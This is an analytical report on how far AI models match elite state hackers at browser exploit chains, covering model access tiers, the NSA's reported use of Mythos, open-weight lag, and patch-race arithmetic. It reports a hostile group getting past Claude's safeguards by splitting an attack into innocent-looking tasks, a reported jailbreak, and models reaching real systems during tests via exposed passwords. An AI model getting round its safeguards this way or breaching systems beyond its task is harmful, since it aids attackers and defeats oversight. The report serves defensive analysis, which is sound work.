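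The campaign is also weak evidence of how well AI can reach one particular person through a web page. AI clearly helps get people to click. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Microsoft finding that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing emails written by AI as on ordinary ones. But that finding is about people in general, and a wary official may behave differently. No public test has measured whether a model can learn a chosen person's habits and then get an exploit to them through a hacked website, an advertisement or a phone company.

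### The comparison part by part

The judgements in the last column are estimates, since the best state work is secret.

| Part of the operation | Best public evidence about AI | Does AI match an elite team? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | GPT-6 Astra found zero-days in a hardened browser, an operating system and a widely used database | Probably, and it is likely to be faster |
| Writing the exploit | A perfect score on known V8 flaws, and working exploits for new ones | Nearly or fully |
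| Completing the chain | OpenAI reports one full browser chain, but Irregular saw no success on fully hardened targets | Sometimes, with an unknown amount of expert help |
| Reliability on unknown machines | **None** | Unknown |
| Hardened phones | One flaw that let an app alter text messages | No sign of it |
| Concealment | 52% on evasion tasks, no better than an older model | Probably not |
| Delivery to a chosen person | Persuasive phishing emails, but **none** for the zero-click routes | Perhaps for the bait, otherwise unknown |
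| Staying inside | Claude created backdoors in 2025, but **none** on keeping access for months | Unknown |
| Making use of what is taken | Claude sorted stolen data but took some public information for secrets | Faster, but less trustworthy |

AI does best on tasks where a test can check the answer automatically. This may be partly because those skills are easier to train, but they are also easier to measure, so the unknown rows could include strengths as well as weaknesses.

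### The case that AI has caught up

AI is probably already faster and cheaper than human teams. At the median price, a hundred successful attacks on networks like Zero Energy would cost about $16,800, which would pay one good exploit developer for only a short time. A state can also run a hundred copies of the model at once, whereas with 20 excellent hackers it has to choose what each of them works on.

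An attacker who can try many networks at once doesn't need to be very reliable. Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in three of ten attempts in April, but an attacker who used it on 100 equally weak networks could expect to take over about 30. This suits someone who would be happy with any of the 100. A spy who wants to get into one particular ministry gains much less from repeated attempts, because its defenders may notice the early failures and block the later attempts.

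AI also gives people abilities they didn't have before. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. The engineers skipped years of specialist training, although they weren't typical beginners, since they worked at an AI company and used a model that few others could get.

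The Zero Energy result weakens the common objection that models only repeat techniques they have read about. AISI says both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its simulated networks before. Thesis9 also quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling", since a test that a model passes every time can't measure how much more the model could do.

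### The case that it has not

The publicly known state attacks were discovered because they went wrong, got old or spread too widely. A state's best operations remain undiscovered, so a model that matches the known attacks may still be well behind the best teams. AI companies also keep some of their work secret, but they have a commercial reason to announce their successes, while intelligence services have every reason to hide theirs.

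Exploits may also matter less than most people think. Max Smeets, a political scientist who studies cyber conflict, argues this in *No Shortcuts* (2022), a book about why many states have set up military cyber commands but few have made them effective. He says a cyber force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, and he considers people the most important.

The people Smeets says a force needs include testers, system administrators, linguists, analysts who understand the target, and lawyers, as well as hackers. The force also needs servers that investigators can't easily trace, places to rehearse an attack, and an organisation that gets all these people to work together. Attackers can often get in with n-days, although zero-days attract the most attention. A government that acquired a perfect exploit writer would still lack most of what Smeets describes.

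BlueMoon fits his argument well, since it combined a rare exploit chain with a crude last step. So does the 2025 campaign, in which an AI worked quickly and nonstop to attack about 30 organisations but got into only a few.

But Smeets wrote before AI models could do much of this work, and his argument now also supports the view that they can supply more than exploits. If skilled people are the scarcest resource, a model that can program, translate, test and sort documents relieves the worst shortage. It still can't supply a human source inside a ministry, a cooperative telephone company, or a government that knows what it wants to find out. Smeets was also writing mainly about military forces that want to disrupt an enemy's systems, often at a chosen moment. Spying on somebody through a browser takes less coordination, so the things a model can't supply matter less.

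On balance, his argument holds for whole operations, especially long ones against careful targets. It gives less reason to doubt that AI can carry out a quick theft from a poorly defended network.

### Three different comparisons

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Some ask whether AI working alone can match a state team, some ask whether a novice using AI can, and others ask how much AI improves a state team.

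AI alone would probably lose to an elite state team over a whole operation against a well-defended target, but would often win on speed and price in a network that nobody is monitoring. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) goes further and says that a leading model can carry out the full "kill chain" against a real network by itself. In the company's diagram, that sequence runs from scanning the target to controlling its network, so it leaves out choosing the target beforehand and using the data afterwards. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that wants the United States to speed up its work on AI for cyber attack and defence.

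Accidents offer some evidence of what models do without an attacker directing them. In the summer of 2026, models from four American companies reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that they mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Many human hackers get in the same way, but these accidents are little evidence of whether the models could have beaten good defences.

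The comparison between a novice using AI and a state team has the least evidence behind it. An expert researcher at Hacktron had to put in 20 hours to get an exploit out of an older Claude model, and a beginner wouldn't have known which sessions to abandon. CSIS makes the same point about criminals, who often can't recognise the mistakes in AI-written code.

One person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to breach nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. CSIS describes a capable operator who directed every stage, though people sometimes cite the breach as a novice's success. Newer models need less supervision, so the gap between novices and capable operators is probably shrinking. A novice using a model as strong as Astra without safeguards might now produce a working browser exploit, but would still have to choose a worthwhile target, deliver the exploit and avoid getting caught.

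Ordinary attackers are using AI more. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). But the NCSC says these attackers exploit no new weaknesses. So far, AI seems to have made them more active but not much closer to a state team.

**A state team with AI against one without.** The team with AI has a clear advantage. If AI really did 80 to 90% of the work in the 2025 campaign, and if human hours were the only limit, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations:

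1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 and 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10

The real gain is surely smaller, because people have to check for invented passwords and false secrets, and some of the extra operations will fail. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is highly likely to help hostile groups work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but unlikely to fundamentally change their goals.

CSIS thinks the strongest states gain relatively little, because AI only refines what they could already do. It cites the security company CrowdStrike's view that groups in the middle gain most, since they know enough to check a model's work but used to lack the staff to operate at the pace AI allows. This made sense when AI mainly wrote phishing emails and short programs. It is less convincing now that a model can build a browser exploit chain, because more exploits are of little use without tested implants,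 hidden servers and routes to targets, all of which elite teams already have.

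## Who can use the most capable models?

By December 2026, any paying customer could use the same underlying model that Anthropic gives to vetted hackers, but with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with attacks. Makers of open-weight models can't enforce safeguards, because anyone can download the models and run them independently. These models are also worse at writing browser exploits, and the best of them probably trail the closed models by six months to a little over a year.

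| Who has access | Models | Terms | What is known about their exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | Unreleased models | The company's own rules | Very little, though some found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet |
| Governments | Mythos models, in the United States and Britain | Negotiated and mostly secret | Mythos found flaws in classified American systems within hours |
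| Vetted security teams | Claude Mythos 5.2, GPT-6 Cyber | Approval by the company | The older Mythos Preview ran its own code through 18 of 41 V8 flaws |
| Paying customers | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 | A fee, with safeguards on | Highly capable if the safeguards fail |
| Anyone | Open-weight models such as GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 | None that the maker can enforce | Neither got past V8's sandbox in May |

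### From Project Glasswing to an application form

In April, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that build or defend widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, which make Safari, Chrome and Edge. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it didn't name. Members could use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws. Once Anthropic's free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

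The think tank IAPS pointed out in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that the programme seemed to leave out the big makers of control equipment for power grids and water plants. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, including some in power, water and healthcare.

In its June announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic also admitted that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone. A week later, it announced a public version anyway, called Fable 5. The safeguards may have been nearly ready by then. On 12 June the White House barred foreign nationals from using the new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber,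 Tech Customers* (2026). The order followed a dispute over a reported jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The government lifted the ban about two weeks later without publicly explaining why.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access that security teams can now apply for. One of them, Defense Access, is open to individuals and covers work such as analysing malware or checking whether a reported flaw is real. Anthropic aims to decide those applications in two days.

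Developing exploits requires Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations and covers up to 75 people at each. Organisations must run background checks on staff and show that they do this kind of work professionally. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It covers up to 25 people, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Glasswing's existing members move to Specialized Access.

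Approved teams may work only on their own organisation's systems unless Anthropic separately approves work for clients. Anthropic also keeps most users' data for a time to look for misuse. These conditions should keep out most criminals. A state willing to run a convincing front company is harder to exclude, but Anthropic could see the work it did with the model.

Access is also cheaper now. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund of credits for open-source maintainers, who often can't afford even the lower prices.

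OpenAI restricts access in a similar way. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit its strongest cyber functions to trusted testers. The model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability by OpenAI's measure. GPT-6 Cyber appears to be the restricted version.

By choosing who can use their most capable models, Anthropic and OpenAI influence who can defend themselves well. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this a new centre of power in cybersecurity, where advantage used to come mostly from talent, data and infrastructure.

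### What paying customers get

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public version has stronger safeguards. Anthropic trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs screen messages between the user and the model and block those that look harmful. Because the underlying model can write a browser exploit, whether an ordinary customer can get one depends mostly on how well the safeguards work.

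Anthropic's own test scores show how quickly ordinary products reach the ability of restricted models. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on the cyber test CyScenarioBench, while Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had limited to a small set of vetted organisations, scored 61.7%. Opus 5.5 was also slightly better at rediscovering known flaws, scoring 81.3% to Mythos 5.1's 78.3%. Neither test measures browser exploits specifically. The 61% that Anthropic lists for GPT-6 Cyber isn't comparable, because each company's CyScenarioBench score comes from different tasks.

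Hostile groups do get some use out of safeguarded models. The Chinese group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 split the attack into tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic reported further cases of misuse in September 2026 (Trevithick, 2026, *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles*). In one of them, an Iran-linked group used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. Asking a safeguarded model for a complete browser exploit chain is much more conspicuous, and we can't tell from these cases whether anyone has obtained one that way.

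Even spies who can get past the safeguards on an American company's model also have a reason to avoid it, because the company may have a record of any exploit they write with it and of the account that asked for it. If they run a weaker model on their own computers, the company gets no such record.

Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, said it was also building systems that could switch between models in case its hackers "want an open-source made-in-China model" (Axios, *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026).

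### What the NSA does with Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and helps protect American government networks. It has used Mythos since at least 19 April, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported this, citing two anonymous sources. It was unclear what the agency was using the model for, though most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

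The news was awkward for the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA. The department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was trying to stop doing business with the company, because Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

The Financial Times later reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. The newspaper's sources were unnamed people familiar with the arrangement, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says the model could be used to break into networks in China and Iran, but does not say that it has been. The article also says it is unclear whether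 the engineers take part in active operations.

The fullest account is an August New York Times article, also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials told the Times that the NSA had Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was using it to test the American military's defences and look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Current and former officials also described tests of whether Mythos could hack highly protected foreign networks. One former senior official said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

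More has been reported about a test of Mythos on America's own systems, though people often exaggerate the result. In June, Senator Mark Warner passed on a claim from the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd, that Mythos had broken into nearly all of the country's classified systems within hours. An unnamed official later told the Associated Press that the model had found flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours but, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) points out, did not say that it had exploited them that fast. The agencies were testing their own defences, possibly with more access than an outside attacker would have.

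The NSA therefore almost certainly uses Mythos, and very likely uses it to look for ways into foreign networks. No official has confirmed on the record that the agency has broken into one with the model's help. The reports concern networks in general, so they don't show whether the agency uses Mythos to write browser exploits.

Other agencies have access for defence. CISA, the American cyber defence agency, is using Mythos to scan government code for flaws, according to unnamed sources in The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Britain's counterparts to the NSA have said they can use the model through AISI.

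### How long the lead lasts

ExploitBench, the test of 41 V8 flaws, provides the most direct comparison of closed and open-weight models on browsers. In May, all the closed models in the comparison above did better than the open-weight GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6. The test therefore shows a lag but not its length in months, which you could normally measure by finding the older closed model that an open-weight model has just matched.

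Estimates of the lag in general ability are easier to find. IAPS cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones, and infers that China could match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. American experts told The New York Times that China was perhaps six months behind, or less. Semafor puts the top open-source models less than a year behind. Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

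These estimates may be too short for browser exploits, because Mythos Preview was unusually good at cyber tasks. Epoch AI put it about seven months ahead of the existing trend. If Chinese developers are seven months behind the trend, and not seven months behind the jump, they would need about 14 months to match it:

7 + 7 = 14

That would be June 2027. Epoch AI's range of three to 13 months for the jump gives anything from February to December 2027.

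But OpenAI caught up much faster. Its GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench within about five months of Mythos Preview's announcement, so the jump was evidently not hard for a well-funded rival to repeat. A reasonable guess is that an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting V8 by the middle of 2027. One may already have done so, since the May results are too old to rule it out.

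Chinese developers could also have a closed model better than anything they publish. Olivia Shen of the USSC, an Australian research centre, has said China or others could be developing models just as advanced as Mythos. Outsiders would learn about such a model only if its owner announced it or somebody caught it in use.

A lead measured in months also means more when progress is fast. IAPS reports a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months, compared with every eight months previously. At the old rate, a model seven months behind would have a bit over half the leader's capability. At the new one, it would have less than a third:

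2^(7/8) ≈ 1.8 and 2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4

But an attacker only needs a model that can exploit a current Chrome flaw, even if the leading models are far more capable. The lead matters more for defenders, who can use the months before a capability spreads to fix the flaws that attackers would use it to find.

In June, the heads of the Five Eyes' cyber security agencies warned that AI would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months", in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agency heads were addressing business leaders and urged them to make their organisations more resilient.

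In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies gave a similar deadline in an open letter (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Some of the signatories sell security products, so they benefit if customers take the warning seriously. The agencies have less commercial motive, and their timeline fits the estimates above. But they were predicting what the best models would soon do, not when China or the public would have such a model.

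### What could shorten or extend it

China's biggest handicap is a shortage of computing power. The New York Times reports that China is probably years behind in making the advanced chips that AI needs. More computing power helps a developer train a better model. It also improves the results from an existing model, as AISI found when it gave models more tokens for its simulated attacks.

The chip shortage should delay the development of a Chinese model more than it limits espionage once the model is finished. Running Mythos Preview cost roughly $1,400 for each V8 flaw it exploited to run its own code, and a spy service might need only a few dozen exploits a year. Attacking thousands of networks at once would take far more chips.

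American policy has also made the shortage less predictable. The Trump administration stopped sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them again in July in return for a share of the revenue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, told the Times that the Trump administration's position on export controls had been "incoherent". Since August, the government has reviewed new models from the leading American companies, but it exempts open models, including Chinese ones.

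Theft could end the lead at once. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever copies them has the model. The thief would avoid the cost of training and could run the model without the company watching, but would still need suitable chips. A China-linked campaign stole intellectual property from technology companies in 2025, which shows interest in such targets. The thief would have only that one model, though, and the lead would start to grow again when the company released its next one.

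A slower method is distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's strong model a great many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Safeguards should keep most exploits out of those answers. But Anthropic says Mythos Preview's cyber skill came from its general coding and reasoning ability, so an imitator could probably gain some of that skill from harmless programming tasks alone.

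Misusing an account gives an attacker much less, because the company can notice and close the account. That access can still be enough to build one exploit, which keeps working without the model until somebody fixes the flaw.

American companies can extend their lead by not releasing their best models, since rivals then can't query them. Most defenders can't use those models either. Public comparisons probably understate the lead because they leave out models the companies are still testing.

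### A state's capability in private hands

Private companies could build browser exploit chains long before AI models could. But a spyware vendor sells specific exploits, mostly to governments, and has to replace them when someone fixes the flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI have models with a general ability to find new flaws, and they also sell those models to office workers. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has said that comparing AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons" would not be misplaced. The New York Times answers that only states held nuclear weapons in the early Cold War, whereas private companies build AI and sell it to the public.

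Cryptography is the clearest example so far. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic published the details.

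The next discovery was more serious. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They kept the details secret. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics rather than the code, so users have to move to different methods. The companies say that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat.

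They have not named the weak algorithms or published their methods. If one of the algorithms protects connections between browsers and websites, tampering with network traffic could again become an easier way to deliver a drive-by exploit. Outsiders cannot judge from the statement how likely that is.

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their findings first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. On 2 December, the NSA had already urged a faster move to the new standards, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies' findings prompted that warning. Both companies now plan to switch their systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

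An intelligence agency that finds a weakness like this can keep it secret and use it against other countries. Here, two companies knew about the weakness and chose whom to tell. Their statement mentions only the US government. They were not entirely free to choose, since that government had forced Anthropic's best models offline in June. But the government also seems to depend, for now, on a few private companies for an ability it would once have expected to build or buy in secret. The NSA kept using Mythos while the Pentagon was trying to ban its maker.

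## Does AI help those who attack browsers or those who fix them?

AI helps both, but at different times and on different machines. For a while in 2026, Google and Mozilla used it to fix flaws in Chrome and Firefox at more than ten times their previous pace, which should eventually make an up-to-date browser harder to break into. But every published fix shows attackers where a flaw was, and AI shortens the time they need to exploit it. That puts people who update late at greater risk, and people who never update at even greater risk.

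### How to tell who has the advantage

The offence-defence balance compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of preventing one. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, also counts what each side stands to gain, subtracting the cost of each side's operation from its value. She compares two particular opponents because the result depends on their skills and technology, and she thinks sweeping claims about cyberspace as a whole are misguided.

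Defence can cost less than attack and still come too late. On 6 August, a student researcher in Seoul reported one of the flaws behind the BlueMoon exploit kit, which let it escape V8's sandbox, and Google paid him $2,500. Brokers have offered up to $3 million for a working Chrome exploit. An exploit takes far more work than a report, but defence still looks cheaper. Spies were using the flaw 22 days after the report, 11 days before Google's fix reached users.

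A Belfer Center brief based on Slayton's article attributes the apparent advantage of attackers mainly to their simple goals and to poor management by defenders, so she would probably blame organisation rather than technology. Her main case is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment machines, which she thinks probably cost the attackers more than the defenders. But she also finds that attackers do worse against physical machinery than against information networks, so the case is weaker evidence about spying through a browser.

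Researchers have argued for years about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collected nine arguments for attackers and nine for defenders from earlier work.

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when both sides invest more, the growing investment first favours attackers and later favours defenders. An article in War on the Rocks explains why this would apply to software. At first, better searches mostly help attackers find flaws that defenders have missed, but eventually defenders find all the flaws and attackers have none left to use.

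Take a browser with 100 flaws (an invented number), and suppose each side has the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. The attacker can use the flaws that it finds and the defender misses:

100 × p × (1 − p)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

If AI raises both sides' chance of finding each flaw from 10% to 50%, the attacker ends up with many more flaws that defenders have missed. If it raises both to 99%, the attacker has almost none. But one flaw may be enough to start an attack, and even at 99% there is a 63% chance that, of the 100 flaws, the attacker has found at least one that defenders missed. To win, defenders need an extremely thorough search, fewer flaws in the first place, or more layers that each require a separate flaw.

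This calculation assumes that the two sides search independently and that nobody adds new flaws. If both use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours whoever searches first. That should usually be the browser makers, who can search their code before they release it. But they also change their code every day, so there are always new flaws to find.

### Thousands of fixes

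Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in Firefox throughout 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws fixed in a single version of Firefox, and outsiders reported 41 of April's total. Of the flaws Mozilla has described, one was 15 years old and another was 20.

Earlier AI tools produced too many false alarms to be useful. Newer ones write and run a test that should trigger the suspected flaw, so they can discard any they can't reproduce. They also found several ways out of Firefox's process sandbox. These are notoriously hard to find by fuzzing, the older method of feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs.

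Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, which means ordinary browsing could trigger them. Mozilla doesn't build exploits to check whether an attacker could use the flaws, so the number of dangerous ones is unknown. Most would be useful only as part of an exploit chain.

Google had similar results. Its *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that the company fixed 1,072 security flaws in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. One flaw that its AI tools found had been in Chrome for over 13 years and would have let a hijacked renderer trick the browser into reading the user's files. By the end of July, Google had fixed over 1,800 flaws that year, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*.

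If Chrome were running out of flaws, the number of fixes should eventually fall. The number per version did fall, but Google now releases versions twice as often. The weekly figures below are estimates, calculated by dividing each version's total fixes by the length of its release cycle.

| Chrome version | Security fixes | Fixes per week |
|---|---|---|
| 149 and 150 (by July) | 1,072 | 134 |
| 152 (August) | 327 | 82 |
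| 156 (October) | 353 | 177 |
| 158 (November) | 204 | 102 |

The August figure comes from Google (2026), the October one from Google's release notes, and the November one from Arntz (2026), in *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help*. The figures do not clearly decline, so defenders probably haven't reached the point where little is left to find.

The number of fixes a company reports also depends on how it counts them. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports 167 fixes in October's Firefox release, with help from OpenAI's tools. But Braun and Kerschbaumer explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026) that Mozilla now issues a separate notice for each memory flaw it finds, instead of grouping them as it used to. They warn that such counts are not a reliable measure of security.

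The number of real attacks would be a better measure, and it hasn't obviously fallen. On 8 September, Google fixed the seventh Chrome zero-day that attackers had used in 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome 153 Patches Seventh Zero-Day of 2026* (2026). Google's yearly review listed at most eight in all browsers for 2025. Spies were still breaking into Chrome after some 2,000 of its flaws had been fixed. The zero-day counts are small, however, and they leave out every attack that nobody noticed.

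In an April post quoted by Willison (2026), Bobby Holley, Firefox's technology chief, was more hopeful: "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." He may be right, but finding flaws is only the first step.

### Reports waiting for repair

Goldstein writes in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed when Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Goldstein quotes Lucas Nelson, a cybersecurity investor, who said that discovery was speeding up while "remediation still moves at human speed".

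This is only partly true of Chrome. By March 2026, Google had received more reports of flaws than in all of 2025. Checking one report used to take a person from five minutes to more than half an hour. Google now has software that discards duplicates, tests whether the flaw is real, estimates its severity and sends it to the right developer. AI models then generate proposed fixes for most flaws, and other models check these for faults before a developer reviews them.

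Chrome still had a long queue of reported flaws in September. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) dates the reports that led to the 230 fixes in Chrome 153, which came out on 8 September. More than half of the reports dated from March, April or May. The fix for one high-severity flaw, in the code that handles audio and video formats, came out 189 days after the flaw was reported.

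Google fixes the worst flaws much faster. The five critical ones in Chrome 153 had waited 11 to 31 days, and the six in Chrome 156 had waited five to 17. Google says that checking, fixing, testing and releasing takes one to two days. That can't be typical, but it may be true of urgent fixes released in the small updates between versions.

Fixing the worst flaws first is sensible, but it is hard to judge a flaw's severity in isolation. Google rated the flaw that let BlueMoon escape V8's sandbox as medium severity, presumably because an attacker needs another exploit to reach it, but the spies had such an exploit.

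### The patch race in days

Proofpoint saw BlueMoon's first known attack 21 days after the fix for its V8 compiler flaw became public, and users got that fix after 27 days:

27 − 21 = 6 days

Whether Chrome's new two-week release cycle would have closed that six-day gap depends on how the fix travels.

Developers first add a fix to the main copy of the code. The fix can then wait for the next major version, which spends time in public testing, or Google can copy it straight into the version people already use and send it out in a weekly update.

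A fix that waits for the next version takes longer to reach users than the two-week cycle suggests. According to Mason and Ravichandran, Chrome 154 was already in testing on 8 September, two weeks before its planned release. A fix that just made it into that version would take at least 14 days to reach users, while one that just missed it would take at least 28 because it would have to wait for Chrome 155. The average is about 21 days, which is how long BlueMoon took to appear.

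| How the fix travels | Days until users can install it | Compared with an attack on day 21 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened in August | 27 | 6 days late |
| Two-week version, just caught | At least 14 | Up to 7 days early |
| Two-week version, just missed | At least 28 | At least 7 days late |
| Next weekly update | Up to 7, plus testing | Probably early |
| Two updates a week | Up to 4, plus testing | Probably early |

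The two-week cycle alone would have beaten BlueMoon about half the time, and copying the fix into a weekly update would probably have beaten it easily. But Chrome already had weekly updates in August, and the fix still took 27 days, arriving between two major versions. The delay must have come mostly from deciding to copy the fix or from testing it, and more frequent releases wouldn't shorten either step.

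Google is trying out two Chrome security updates a week. *Google pushes second Chrome update this week* (Arntz, 2026) describes a week in November when Google shipped two.

Users then have to install the fix. Chrome downloads updates in the background but applies them only when it restarts, and people put that off. Suppose a fifth of the users who still need the fix restart each day (an invented rate). If the fix came out on day 14, this share would still be exposed when the attack started on day 21:

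0.8^7 ≈ 0.21

Google is researching how to replace parts of Chrome while it is running, so that most updates won't need a restart. On Macs, Chrome already restarts by itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open. Companies can force their staff to restart Chrome. They can also choose a version that gets new features every eight weeks but security fixes every week, according to Android Authority. Google recommends that most companies use the version that gets new features every two weeks, because it is more secure.

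Attackers are getting faster too. BlueMoon's developer may have needed far fewer than 21 days. Hacktron's researcher took a week to build a two-stage exploit with an older Claude model. If a better model can do the same in two or three days, even weekly updates will often come too late.

The models that can do this may also be getting easier to obtain. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla has seen signs that the model GLM 5.3 can use Firefox's fixes to attack older versions. The model's open-weight predecessor, GLM 5.1, never got past V8's sandbox in May's tests. The report is second-hand, and an attack on Firefox may still be far from a full exploit chain, but the reported progress fits the estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about a year or less.

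Google and Mozilla usually keep their discussion of a flaw private until most users have updated, but the fix itself is public. The large number of fixes may offer some protection by making the exploitable flaws harder to pick out, a task Hacktron's model did badly in April. That protection won't last if newer models can sort through the changes cheaply.

### How long a secret exploit lasts

A state that keeps an exploit secret risks losing it when somebody else finds the same flaw and reports it. In 2017 RAND, an American research institute, estimated that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of secretly held flaws in a year. An exploit chain that needs three flaws survives the year only if nobody finds any of them:

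0.943 × 0.943 × 0.943 ≈ 0.84

At RAND's rate, a chain had an 84% chance of lasting a year, so a state could build up a stockpile and expect most of it to keep working. If AI raised the rate to 50%, the chance would drop to 12.5%:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

| Yearly chance that someone finds each flaw | Three-flaw chains left after a year, out of ten | Time until half the chains are lost |
|---|---|---|
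| 5.7% | About eight | 3.9 years |
| 50% | About one | 4 months |

The 50% is an assumption, because RAND's figure predates AI tools that search for flaws and a measured rate for 2026 is lacking. Google's counts offer a rough check. Chrome 149 and 150 had 536 fixes each on average, and the 23 versions before them had at most 47 each, so the pace rose at least 11.5-fold. If a state's secret flaws became that much more likely to be found, the yearly rate would be:

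1 − 0.943^11.5 ≈ 0.49

This is close to 50%, but it could easily be too high or too low. Flaws that a state's experts chose to keep may be harder to find than average, and RAND studied many kinds of software, not just browsers. But the calculation leaves out everyone outside Google who searches Chrome for flaws.

The rate may also differ between the parts of a chain. BlueMoon's Windows exploit apparently stayed usable from 2025 until September 2026, while its two browser flaws were already public. If browser flaws had a 50% yearly rate and Windows flaws still had RAND's rate, a chain like BlueMoon's would have about a 24% chance of lasting a year:

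0.5 × 0.5 × 0.943 ≈ 0.24

All these figures assume that people find the three flaws independently. If one AI search tends to find all three together, a chain's chance of surviving the year is higher than the product. But if a state uses the same Windows flaw in ten chains, one report can disable all ten.

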